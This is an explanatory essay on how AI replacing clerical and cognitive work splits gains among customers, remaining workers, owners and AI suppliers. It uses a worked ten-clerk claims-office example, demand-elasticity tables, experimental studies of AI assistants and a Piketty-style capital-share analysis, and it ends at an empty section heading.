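# AI and the displacement of workers: who gains, and who gets access to the machines

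## How replacing work with AI divides gains and losses

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do some of the clerical and cognitive work that employers used to pay people to do, such as checking claims and invoices, answering customers, translating and writing software. Displacement is the loss of paid work because a machine now does the tasks. Layoffs are the most obvious form, but an employer also causes displacement when it stops hiring for a job, even if it dismisses no one.

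When an employer replaces workers with AI, some of the money it saves on wages goes to the company that supplies the AI. The rest can go to customers as lower prices, to the remaining staff as higher pay, or to the firm's owners as profit. People disagree about what decides the split and whether any of the money will reach those who lost the work.

That disagreement is about two hundred years old. In 1819 the economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not lessen the demand for labour. Two years later he took it back in a new chapter of his *Principles*, writing that whatever raises a country's net revenue may also "deteriorate the condition of the labourer" (quoted in Knowable Magazine). *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) suggests that events in the cotton industry probably changed his mind. Cotton was becoming one of Britain's largest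 industries, yet the real wages of handloom weavers fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820.

Korinek and Stiglitz's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017) distinguishes two ways a new machine makes some people richer than others. First, its inventors earn a surplus. Part of this is usually a rent, meaning income above the cost of developing the invention, which they can collect because competitors cannot easily enter the market. Second, the machine changes employers' demand for different kinds of labour and capital, which changes wages and returns on capital. If redistribution cost nothing, the winners could always pay the losers enough to leave everyone better off. Korinek and Stiglitz add that economists set themselves too easy a goal if they stop there without explaining how the payment would come about.

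### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Most jobs contain several kinds of work, and a machine may be able to do only some of them, so economists who study automation seldom start by asking whether it can do a whole job. A claims clerk at an insurer enters details into a database, checks them against the policy, phones the claimant, decides whether the story is plausible and writes the decision letter. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, treat such tasks as the building blocks of work. In their account, a task pays well when it needs know-how few people have. US air traffic controllers and school crossing guards both prevent collisions, but the controllers earn about $145,000 a year and the guards about $40,000, because almost any able-bodied adult can learn the guard's job within three days.

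Researchers often estimate the share of an occupation's tasks that current AI could do or speed up, and call that share the occupation's exposure. High exposure does not show that anyone has lost a job, and pay for the workers who stay could rise or fall.

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, use two kinds of clerk to show how automation can raise pay in one job and lower it in another. Computers took over many routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks, leaving the accounting clerks mostly with problem-solving that takes training and the inventory clerks mostly with counting, stocking and weighing. Between 1980 and 2018, the average real hourly pay of accounting clerks rose from about $13 to about $18 while their employment fell. Inventory clerks' pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43 while their employment rose. Autor and Thompson argue that this happened because more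 people could now do the inventory job and fewer could do the accounting one. They find the same pattern across some 300 US occupations, though they accept that employment of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because each clerk became so productive that employers needed fewer of them.

So the pay of the clerks who keep their jobs depends on which tasks the machine takes, as well as on how many.

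### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) gives the standard account of how automation affects demand for labour. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, so employers need less labour to produce the same amount, which is called the displacement effect. The productivity effect works in the opposite direction. Production gets cheaper, so the firm may sell more and need more people for the tasks that machines still cannot do, or its customers may spend their savings on things other people make. Technology also creates new tasks that people do better than machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect, because it puts labour back into production.

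The productivity effect may or may not outweigh the displacement of workers, and both outcomes occurred in the cotton industry. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of labour in the early 1700s and about 300 hours by around 1795. Many hand spinners lost their work. But cheap yarn created more work for weavers, and many former spinners took up weaving, which was still done by hand and which people could learn easily and do at home. Then the power loom automated weaving as well. The displaced workers had few other trades to go to, and new kinds of work did not become widespread until after about 1850.

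Technologies can affect the same occupation in different ways. Acemoglu and colleagues compare how an electric cable stripper, a robot that installs cable, and the arrival of fibre-optic networks affect electricians. The stripper makes electricians faster at what they already do, and their pay may rise or fall depending on how much the price of an installation drops. The robot replaces them at a task and makes their skill at it worth little. Fibre optics gave them new things to install and new skills to charge for. Other tools let less expert workers do what only experts could do before, which helps those workers and may hurt the experts.

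Economists track how income is divided overall using the labour share, the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits. The rest is the capital share. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that automation on its own always lowers the labour share of the industry that adopts it, while new tasks raise it.

A lower labour share does not have to mean lower wages. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, start from a simple identity:

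average wage = labour share × output per worker

Suppose the average worker produces $100,000 a year and the labour share is 60%, so the average wage is $60,000. If automation raises output per worker to $125,000 and cuts the labour share to 52%, the average wage rises to $65,000. If output per worker reaches only $110,000, the same cut in the labour share lowers the wage to $57,200. The effect on wages therefore depends heavily on the size of the productivity gain. Economists use the term "so-so" automation for machines that displace many people but barely raise output.

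Autor and Kausik limit their result to a competitive economy where labor's share of income falls because of better technology or more capital. If the share falls because firms have gained market power or are collecting rents, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall with nothing to offset the loss. Average wages can also rise while particular groups of workers lose badly.

Another reason higher output per worker may not raise pay is that employers base hiring on what one more worker would add, which economists call marginal productivity. A warehouse that runs almost unattended has very high output per employee but little reason to hire another. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that automation widens this gap between average and marginal productivity.

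### Why AI reaches office work

Computers have been taking over clerical tasks for decades, but only those a programmer could write down as a series of exact steps. Autor's *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* describes this barrier with a remark by the philosopher Michael Polanyi: "We can know more than we can tell." People recognise faces, make persuasive arguments and ride bicycles without being able to state the rules they follow. Economists call this tacit knowledge. Conventional software could work out an insurance payout from a table of rates, but it could not read a rambling letter about a burst pipe and judge whether the damage fitted the story, because nobody could state all the rules for doing so.

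Current AI systems learn from examples, so their developers do not need to write the rules down. This makes it possible to use AI for work that requires judging individual cases, including much of what clerks, lawyers and programmers do. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, calls AI a form of "synthetic labor". A company owns it like a machine, but it does cognitive tasks without tiring, and the company can copy it at little cost. Earlier machines mostly replaced physical effort and made thinking more valuable.

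How far AI supplies tacit knowledge is still in dispute. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) notes that some economic models assume AI provides the tacit, context-specific part of a job, while its own model assumes AI provides the codified part, the kind found in manuals and textbooks. The difference affects which workers lose out. If AI mainly supplies codified knowledge, an experienced clerk's judgement stays scarce and may even gain value, but if AI supplies the judgement too, the clerk's experience loses value.

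An employer can use the same AI system to do a task in the worker's place (automating use) or to help the worker do it (complementary use). Hollywood screenwriters have experienced something like both. Acemoglu and colleagues note that the writers welcomed word processors, which saved them time, but went on a long strike in 2023 partly over AI, which threatened to make storytelling itself cheap.

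### A claims office with ten clerks

A hypothetical claims office employs ten clerks at $50,000 each and handles 10,000 claims a year for several insurers. It rents an AI system that can do 40% of the work, or about two days a week of each clerk's job. The manager combines the remaining work into six full-time jobs, and four clerks lose their jobs. The office saves $200,000 a year in wages, pays the AI supplier $60,000 and keeps the remaining $140,000.

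The manager had other options. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) says a firm can share the gain through higher pay or shorter hours, use it to expand, or cut staff and keep the surplus. In Marciniak's account, the outcome depends on whether the AI replaces or assists the workers, who owns the system and its data, how much competition the firm faces, and how strongly the workers can bargain. The claims office has already chosen to replace workers, which leaves competition and bargaining to decide where the $140,000 goes.

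Suppose the office has strong competitors. They can rent the same AI, and sooner or later one of them offers the insurers a lower price, which the office has to match. Once prices have fallen as far as costs allow, the whole $140,000 has gone to the insurers, or $14 a claim. The six remaining clerks still earn $50,000, because the office can find other people at that wage, and the owners make what they made before. An office that adopts AI early keeps the money until its rivals catch up. Whether the insurers pass the $14 on to their policyholders depends on how hard they compete with one another.

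If the office had no competitors and the clerks had a strong union, the union might win the whole $140,000 for the six who remain, raising each one's pay by about $23,300 to about $73,300. It could instead demand the money for the four who left, giving each of them $35,000 a year, or 70% of their old pay. A union that answers mainly to people still in the job may not choose this. The union also needs competitors to stay away or sign the same agreement, since a non-union office could otherwise undercut the price and take the work.

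Without competitors or a union, the owners keep the $140,000. Acemoglu and Johnson describe a general rule that when workers have little bargaining power, firms keep most of the gain from a new technology, or new firms enter the market and compete the gain away. The six clerks' pay might even fall, since four experienced people are now looking for the same kind of job.

| Change per year | Strong competitors | Strong union | Neither |
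|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | +$140,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Six remaining clerks | 0 | +$140,000 | 0 |
| Owners of the office | 0 | 0 | +$140,000 |
| AI supplier, before its own costs | +$60,000 | +$60,000 | +$60,000 |
| Four displaced clerks | −$200,000 | −$200,000 | −$200,000 |

*The union column assumes that the union wins the money for the clerks who remain.*

Every column adds up to zero. The office handles the same 10,000 claims as before, and $200,000 has moved from four people to others. Society comes out ahead only when the four clerks do something else of value. If each finds a new job at $40,000, their joint loss shrinks to $40,000, and whoever received the $140,000 could cover that loss and still have $100,000. If none of them finds work, the $140,000 cannot cover the $200,000 in lost pay. In this office, Korinek and Stiglitz's point that the winners could compensate the losers therefore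 depends on the clerks finding new work. Their chances of finding it depend on how much demand the lower prices or higher incomes create elsewhere.

Real offices fall somewhere between these cases. The supplier's $60,000 is also an assumption, and a supplier with no rivals could charge much more. In the model economy of *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), workers whose skills complement AI do worst when the AI supplier is an unregulated monopoly.

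### Ownership, access and control

Proposals to give workers a better deal often run together three different things that a person can have in relation to a machine.

- **Ownership** is a claim on the profits. One of the displaced clerks has a pension fund that holds shares in the AI supplier, and so receives a very small part of the $60,000.
- **Access** is the ability to use the machine. Another clerk rents the same AI model and starts handling claims for small insurers from home.
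- **Control** is the power to decide how people build and use it. A staff council at the office wins a rule that the AI may draft letters but that a clerk must make every decision to refuse a claim.

A person can have one of these without the others. The clerk with the pension fund has no say over the system. The clerk working from home may do well, and Zeytoon-Nejad suggests that in many occupations the competition that matters will be between workers who use AI well and those who do not. But this clerk has no vote on whether the supplier raises the price or withdraws the model.

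*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) found that people who call for "democratising" AI may mean wider use, wider participation in development, shared profits or shared governance. These goals can conflict. The paper's example is an AI tool for discovering drugs, which someone could also use to find new poisons. A public that controlled the tool might well vote to restrict access to it, and could still share the benefits by making the medicines available to everyone who needs them.

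In the cotton trade, ownership, use and control of the machines tended to go together. Before a parliamentary committee that reported in 1780, spinners complained that the small spinning jennies were "in the Hands of the Poor" and the patent machines mostly belonged to the rich. A family with a jenny at home owned it, used it and set its own hours. Acemoglu and Johnson write that once the machines were in factories, the owners decided who could use them and on what conditions. AI rented by subscription differs from the mills because a great many people can use it while a few companies keep ownership and control.

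The main views on AI and work part over questions that the claims office cannot answer by itself:

- Will competition push the savings into lower prices, and will the extra spending give the four clerks new work at similar pay?
- Will machines keep replacing labour across the whole economy, so that most income goes to the people who own them?
- Can a dismissed clerk or a small office rent a model as good as the one the largest firms use, at a price that leaves them something?
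- If private owners would otherwise keep the gains, should the public own the AI companies?
- Could the office have bought a system that made all ten clerks better at their work, and who decides whether anyone builds one?

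## The view that markets will spread the gains

Economists who trust markets to spread the gains from AI expect most offices to have strong competitors, so that the claims office's $140,000 ends up with its customers. The AI supplier also has to keep its price down if other companies sell a comparable model. The customers then buy more of the cheaper service or spend what they save on something else, and either way somebody has to do the extra work. The four clerks lose their jobs, but they find others and pay less for whatever AI has made cheaper.

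Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Director of AGI Economics at Google DeepMind, thinks Ricardo's mistake was to leave out this second round of spending. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2026 that machines did take the jobs Ricardo worried about. Yet the share of prime-age Americans in work is now the highest on record apart from 2000, because people spent their savings on services. Imas does not offer this as a forecast, since nothing guaranteed that people would spend the money on services rather than on more machine-made goods.

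### How much extra demand the clerks need

Before the office rented the AI, it spent $50 to handle each claim. The office now spends $360,000 on 10,000 claims, or $36 each, which is 28% less. Six clerks can handle 10,000 claims with the AI, so ten could handle about 16,700. The office would therefore need 67% more claims to take back all four clerks.

Whether a 28% price cut can bring in 67% more business depends on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. For changes this large, economists compare logarithms:

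elasticity needed = ln(10/6) ÷ ln(50/36) = 0.511 ÷ 0.329 ≈ 1.6

| Elasticity of demand | Claims handled | Clerks needed | Insurers' total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 6.0 | $360,000 |
| 0.5 | 11,800 | 7.1 | $424,000 |
| 1 | 13,900 | 8.3 | $500,000 |
| 1.6 | 16,900 | 10.1 | $609,000 |
| 2 | 19,300 | 11.6 | $694,000 |

*The table assumes that the price falls as far as the cost and that the AI supplier charges $6 a claim.*

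An elasticity of 1 keeps the insurers' spending at $500,000, but some of that money now goes to the AI supplier, so too little is left to employ ten clerks. If the AI were free, a claim would cost $30 and an elasticity of 1 would be enough. If the supplier charged $10 a claim, the office would need an elasticity of about 2.3. Competition among AI suppliers therefore matters to the clerks as well as the customers.

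Claims handling is unlikely to grow this way. The number of claims depends mostly on how many pipes burst and cars collide. Cheaper handling might lower the price of insurance and persuade a few more people to buy it, but if handling made up a tenth of the premium, a 28% saving would lower the premium by less than 3%. One office could still grow by 67% by undercutting slower rivals, but the rivals' clerks would then lose their jobs.

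Demand for software is much more likely to grow as prices fall. Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, thought that demand for programming could expand massively if it got cheaper, so employment in programming might rise. They were less sure about advertising and communication. Patel contrasts software with food, which people stop eating once they have had enough, and Imas adds insulin, which patients do not use more of when it gets cheaper. Demand may also take years to respond. Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch, pointed out in the same interview that cheaper oil would not put many more cars on the road in the short run.

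The economist Torsten Slok, quoted in Fortune (2026), expects people to buy more legal, consulting and financial services as they get cheaper, just as Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient. This effect is known as the Jevons paradox. Fortune cautions that it occurs when a lower price opens up new uses. Demand for legal advice may grow this way, since many people with a dispute go without a lawyer because of the cost, but demand for tax preparation probably won't, because a household files only one return a year.

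All of this is informed guessing. Imas told Patel, "We don't have data on consumer demand elasticities," so for most office work nobody knows whether the elasticity is above or below 1.6.

### Work that buyers want from people

If demand for claims handling does not grow enough, the four clerks need jobs in other industries, and AI might do those jobs too. Imas (2026) argues in *What will be scarce?* that some work will remain because customers want a person to do it. The first example is Starbucks. Making coffee is easy to mechanise, and the company spent years automating its shops and cutting staff. It then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas for each shop.

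Imas calls this part of the economy the relational sector. It consists of goods and services that buyers value more because a human is involved, and it includes the work of teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers and waiters as well as artists. A job can belong to it even if machines do most of the tasks. AI might fill in a doctor's insurance forms and work out the diagnosis, but patients might still pay more to hear it from the doctor. People whose homes have flooded might likewise pay for an insurance policy that lets them talk to a clerk.

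The argument relies on what happened to farming. About 40% of American workers were on farms in 1900, and fewer than 2% are now. Food became cheap, people could eat only so much, and they spent the rest of their money on other things. Imas cites work by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute over 75% of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. So if AI makes people richer, what they buy matters most. In the United States, the top fifth of households spend about 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth overall, and the ratio is much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

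Imas also has experimental evidence that people value human work differently. Imas and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print but 21% to that of an AI-made one, apparently because bidders felt a machine could always produce another.

Trammell has an objection that Imas does not fully answer. Rich people have spent more than poor people on human performers since the Dark Ages, and the world has become hundreds of times richer since then, yet performers' share of total spending is still close to zero. Trammell thinks this is because people kept inventing new things to buy. A Mongolian economist in 1400 might have predicted that once everyone had enough yurts, yoghurt and horses, they would spend all their money on singers. AI could speed up the invention of machine-made goods, which could take the money that Imas expects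 to go to human workers.

Imas replies that performers are the wrong comparison, since education, care, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million people in the US. But that figure counts everyone in those industries, including many whose customers might be happy with a machine. To exclude those workers, researchers would have to measure what buyers will pay to keep a person in each job, and Imas says nobody has collected those data. The evidence from art prints may not apply to services such as nursing homes. Imas also limits the claim to rich countries, and expects trouble for poorer ones that depend on exporting standard goods.

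New work may also pay less. Imas mentions American telephone operators, whose jobs companies automated over about twenty years from 1920. Most of the operators found other work, but at lower pay and often with too few hours.

Imas thinks a worse outcome, in which displaced workers stop spending and the whole economy shrinks, is very unlikely, though some people fear it. The money that workers lose goes to the owners of technology companies, so total spending falls only if those owners no longer want to buy or invest more. Investment, such as building data centres, is also spending.

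### A smaller share of a larger income

Imas accepts that labour's share of national income may fall. Wages can still rise if output per worker grows enough, and Autor and Kausik prove a theorem about when that happens in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, where doubling both workers and capital doubles output.

In such an economy, the labour share at which wages are highest depends only on the amount of capital per worker. Further automation lowers the labour share. It raises wages if the share is above that level and lowers them if the share is below it.

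They then analyse data from the US and eleven other rich countries and conclude that the labour share is above the wage-maximising level in all twelve. For the US, they estimate that cutting the labour share by 1% of its value, say from 60% to 59.4%, would raise average wages by about 2.4%. They attribute about 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the fall in the labour share. In the other countries, the share rose slightly from 1995 to 2021, which they estimate held wage growth back by about 6%.

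The theorem is better supported than the estimates. Autor and Kausik's formula for the wage gain uses the logarithm of capital per hour worked, which depends on the units. If capital is measured in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, and the rest of the formula stays the same, the estimated gain for the US becomes a loss. The 16% estimate is therefore weak evidence about what AI will do.

### Which workers gained in the experiments

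Workers' wages can differ widely from the average, and early experiments with AI assistants suggested that those differences might shrink. In early 2023 Noy and Zhang paid 453 college-educated professionals to write things like press releases, short reports and delicate emails. They offered half of them ChatGPT, which then ran on the model GPT-3.5, for the second of two tasks. That half took 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher. People who did well on the first task tended to do well on the second, but the correlation was only 0.14 with ChatGPT, compared with 0.41 without it, because the weaker writers had improved most.

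Noy and Zhang also found that a third of the people offered ChatGPT said they had submitted its text unedited. Most of those who edited it spent no more than a few minutes, and longer editing did not earn higher grades. The writers had become more equal largely because they were handing in the same machine's work.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents as they gradually received an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the less skilled ones 30% more. Agents with two months' experience did as well with the assistant as agents with more than six months did without it. Some of the gain came from learning, since agents kept part of it when the assistant broke down. The most skilled agents got slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations dropped a little.

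Later experiments have found a similar narrowing in some kinds of work:

- Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, gave randomly chosen customer-service agents at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, an AI assistant. The weaker agents gained most. Customers gave the best agents lower ratings and came back more often with the same problem, apparently because using the assistant drew those agents away from the chat. Across all agents, ratings and speed improved, but there was no significant change in how many customers had to come back.
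- Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, had 1,174 adults in Argentina work out a business problem and write to their boss about it. Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher. With AI the gap was 0.139. In a follow-up test without AI, people who had used it did no worse than the others, but the more educated among them were again ahead by 0.200.

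In other settings the stronger workers gained more, according to two studies cited by Cruces and colleagues. Daniotti and colleagues studied over 160,000 software developers and found gains mainly among the experienced. Otis and colleagues ran an experiment that gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business assistant. Those already doing well gained and those doing badly lost, with no significant effect on average profits.

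*AI and jobs*, a 2025 review of theory, estimates and evidence, finds that less skilled people gain most on well-defined tasks, and that the advantage shifts to skilled people as tasks become complex and open-ended. This pattern fits most of the results above. Running a small business, for example, is more open-ended than answering a customer about a late parcel. In the experiment that *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) describes, people's gains also depended on their ability to work with AI, and some training and guidance narrowed the differences without lowering average performance.

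The size of the gain also varies by setting. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), which pools 23 studies of programming, finds a moderate improvement on average, with larger gains in controlled experiments than in companies and open-source projects.

None of this shows that workers earned more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or on the firm's demand for labour. If every agent resolves 15% more problems and the number of problems stays the same, the firm needs about 13% fewer agents, so the effect on jobs again depends on demand. And when AI lets a beginner do the work of an experienced agent, more people can compete for the job, which is what pushed down inventory clerks' pay in Autor and Thompson's account.

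### Will cheap models catch up?

A laid-off clerk can start a business with AI, and a small office can compete with a large one, only if the AI they can afford is good enough. Frontier models, the most capable at any given time, cost far more to develop than a small company could pay. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that the advantage from this spending will shrink. They call models trained or run on a small budget "meek."

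They measure a model by its loss, which is a score for how badly it predicts the next token (a token is a word or piece of a word). Lower is better. Earlier research had found that loss falls with the amount of computation used in training, C, roughly like this:

loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

No amount of computation removes the 1.7, because human writing is never fully predictable. Ten times as much computation cuts the rest by about 30%. If a model starts with 1.00 of avoidable loss, the first tenfold increase brings it down to 0.70, the next to 0.49 and the one after that to 0.34, so each increase removes less loss than the one before.

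Gundlach and colleagues then compare two developers that each start by spending $1,000 on training a model. One keeps spending $1,000, while the other multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. Chips and training methods improve for both, so each year even the fixed $1,000 buys the equivalent of 3.9 times as much computation as the year before. The gap in loss grows to about 0.20 after a little over three years and then starts to close. After ten years, the richer developer is spending over $300 million on a model and the gap is down to about 0.09. After twenty years, it is about 0.01. Under an older version of the scaling formula, the gap is widest after around ten years instead of three.

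Most people will never train a model, so a second calculation covers users who only run one. Based on price trends, Gundlach and colleagues assume that a fixed budget can run a model nine times as large each year. On that assumption, small users catch up much sooner and can eventually afford to run the best model.

The argument depends on several assumptions:

- **Everyone trains on the same kind of data.** The formula describes models that learn to predict human text. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain about models that learn by trial and error or from text that AI has generated, and developers now rely heavily on such methods.
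- **Improvements reach everyone.** If the leading companies keep their best methods secret, small developers catch up more slowly.
- **Loss tracks usefulness.** A tiny improvement in average prediction might reflect a large new ability, such as having learned arithmetic.

The evidence in 2025 was thin. Gundlach and colleagues found that cheap commercial models were quickly catching up with the best ones on a test of general knowledge. When they compared models by size instead of price, the gap appeared constant or even growing. Checking what small buyers can rent or download today is a better test than either comparison.

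### When a good model is not good enough

The main objection is that in some work, whoever has a small lead gets the whole reward. If a government gives a contract to the bidder with the best system, the bidder with the second-best system earns nothing, even if the two systems are almost equally good. Two lawyers on opposite sides of a case compete in a similar way.

A year later, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson took up this problem with two other researchers in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026). They prove that the gap eventually closes on any measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of questions a model gets right. On measures without a ceiling, the leader usually stays ahead for good.

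The gap between two models can shrink by one measure while growing by another. Suppose a job consists of many steps, all of which have to go right. A model that makes an error in 2% of steps has an even chance of finishing a job of 34 steps, while a model with a 1% error rate has the same chance of finishing one of 69. If the error rates fall to 0.2% and 0.05% some years later, the difference between them shrinks from 1 percentage point to 0.15, but the first model can now manage about 350 steps and the second about 1,400. A buyer who cares about errors per step would hardly notice the difference, while one who wants to hand over long jobs would pay a lot for the better model.

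People who expect markets to spread the gains can reply that a lot of ordinary work can only be done so well. A clerk processing claims either applies the policy correctly or does not, so once a cheap model gets nearly every claim right, a better one has little to add. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of chess. A computer beating Garry Kasparov was once astonishing, and now any cheap smartphone can beat a world champion. The strongest chess programs are still improving, but someone who only wants to beat a human has no reason to pay for them. Fogelson and colleagues themselves expect a few rich companies to dominate some fields and cheap models to spread through others.

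This reply is convincing about the long run but weaker about the next few years, because the gap widens before it closes, even on measures with a ceiling. How well the reply holds also depends on how employers use the AI. An office where a clerk checks each decision needs a model that is reliable on one claim at a time, and a cheap model may soon be good enough for that. An insurer that wants to run its whole claims department without clerks needs a model that can work for weeks without a serious mistake, and it will keep gaining from better models for much longer.

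## The view that owners of capital will take most of the gains

Strong competition prevented the owners of the claims office from keeping the $140,000, but they and the owners of the AI supplier's data centres still earned the ordinary return that investors expect. Capital means the machines, buildings, software and other productive things that people own. When AI takes over work, more of what customers pay goes to the owners of capital and less to wages. If machines did nearly everything, nearly all income would go to the people who owned them, even if every market were competitive.

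In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) made this argument six months before their conversation with Imas. They start from a famous theory of inequality that they think was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

### Piketty's spiral and what held it back

The theory comes from the French economist Thomas Piketty, whose *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* appeared in 2013. Piketty (2016), in *Capital, Predistribution and Redistribution*, calls the book primarily a history of income and wealth, covering more than 20 countries and three centuries, but economists argued mostly about what it implied for the future. According to Bruegel's *The Piketty theory controversy*, the core of the reasoning is that the return on capital, r, is higher than the growth rate of the economy, g, so the wealth of people who save their returns grows faster than the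 economy. A fortune that earns 5% a year, all of it reinvested, is about 11 times as large after fifty years, while an economy that grows at 2% a year is 2.7 times as large.

Wealth also tends to concentrate among those who already have most of it. The rich save more of their income, and they often earn higher returns. Piketty found that American universities with larger endowments earned higher returns on their investments between 1980 and 2010, apparently because a large fund can hire better managers.

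Concentrated ownership makes incomes much more unequal only if the assets owned earn a large share of all income. Trammell and Patel point out that two firms produce 60% to 80% of America's carrots, which hardly affects inequality. So it matters whether capital's share of income rises or falls as the rich accumulate capital. Piketty thought it rose. Trammell and Patel agree with most economists that it fell, because capital and labour were complements, meaning each was of little use without the other. A third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands, so as hammers became plentiful, the return on owning one dropped and workers' wages rose.

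They compare capital to water in a desert. A few families who own all the oases can charge a lot for water. If one family digs another well, it earns more. But if they all keep digging until water is plentiful, the price falls so far that together they earn less than before, even though they have far more water to sell.

The evidence that capital behaved like this is fairly strong:

- A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States.
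- Among countries with the most advanced technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares.
- Inventors have mostly looked for ways to save labour. They would have had less reason to do so if machines could already stand in for workers.
- If machines could already multiply without more workers, each advance in technology could have permanently raised the growth rate. The richest economies have instead grown at a roughly steady pace for a long time.

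Piketty's evidence on the other side is that in the mid-twentieth century Britain and France had less capital relative to output than before or since, and capital's share of income dipped when it should have risen. Trammell and Patel think heavy regulation or wartime destruction may explain this. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who found that the pattern reverses if one leaves out housing and allows properly for depreciation and changing prices. Rognlie concluded that the concentration of capital partly corrects itself, since the rate of profit falls proportionately more than capital grows. The economist Brad DeLong, writing in Project Syndicate, answered Rognlie's conclusion with a "perhaps."

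### The formula behind the argument

Economists often describe how capital and labour combine with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Autor and Kausik write it like this:

Y = A × (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. A is the general level of technology, and α is how heavily production relies on capital. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily firms can swap capital for labour, or labour for capital. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital, firms use σ% more capital per worker.

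In a competitive economy, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, and the same goes for a unit of capital. Working out both amounts from the formula and dividing one by the other gives:

capital income ÷ labour income = α/(1 − α) × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

As capital per worker grows, capital's share falls if σ is below 1, because the exponent is then negative. The share stays the same if σ is exactly 1 and rises if σ is above 1.

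Suppose labour starts with 60% of income, so the ratio of capital income to labour income is 40/60, or 0.667, and capital per worker then grows tenfold. If σ is 0.6, the exponent is −2/3 and the ratio falls to 0.667 × 0.215 = 0.144, which raises labour's share of income to 87%. If σ is 1.5, the exponent is 1/3 and the ratio rises to 0.667 × 2.15 = 1.44, which lowers labour's share to 41%.

| σ | Labour share | Output per worker | Wage | Return on each unit of capital | Total capital income |
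|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 87% | × 1.76 | × 2.56 | × 0.06 | × 0.55 |
| 1 | 60% | × 2.51 | × 2.51 | × 0.25 | × 2.51 |
| 1.5 | 41% | × 3.12 | × 2.14 | × 0.46 | × 4.60 |

*Capital per worker grows tenfold in every row. The number of workers and the technology stay the same.*

In the row for an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of 0.6, owners have ten times as much capital but earn 45% less from it in total. In the row for 1.5, the same increase in capital raises their earnings to 4.6 times the original level, so they can keep accumulating capital without reducing their total income from it.

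Most studies put σ between 0.5 and 1.5. Autor and Kausik estimate 0.92 for the US and 0.72 for eleven other rich countries, though the second estimate is too imprecise to rule out 1. All these figures come from economies where machines still needed people. Trammell told Patel that in one sense nothing has yet been completely automated. Even for computers and electronics made in the US, capital's share is only about 50% once one counts wages along the whole supply chain. Past estimates are therefore a poor guide to an economy in which machines could build, run and repair other machines.

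### What full automation would change

Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean that machines could make everything people value, or a close substitute for it, and that capital is abundant. Some people might still work, but production would no longer need them. Another robot would be useful however many there already were, because it would not need a person to work with it. σ would be above 1 in the formula, and labour's share would keep falling as capital grew. They do not say when this will happen.

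If AI became extremely productive but some important goods and services still depended on human work, people would spend more of their growing incomes on those, and labour's share could rise instead. Imas's relational sector could have this effect, but only if enough customers care strongly enough about having a person involved, and Imas does not predict that they will. Trammell told Patel that the outcome could go either way, and that in principle people might tire of machine-made goods faster than machines could produce them.

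He still thinks capital's share will probably rise, partly because of who saves. Suppose one rich person wants human company and services and soon has enough of everything else, while another wants to explore the universe and never has enough machines. The second has more reason to save and invest, so in the long run people like that own most of the wealth, and what they buy determines where most income goes. Imas replied that if most people had all the machine-made goods they wanted, returns on capital would fall and the rich would have less reason to invest and more reason to spend, but neither had data to settle the question.

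Income inequality would depend on who owned the machines. Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In the US it is about 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone's wealth earned the same return, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

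The outcome could be worse, because rich and poor people hold different kinds of wealth. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in housing, which generally isn't used to build or run AI. The richest 1% own 54% of the publicly traded shares that American households hold, and the poorer half own 1%.

### Private companies and inheritance

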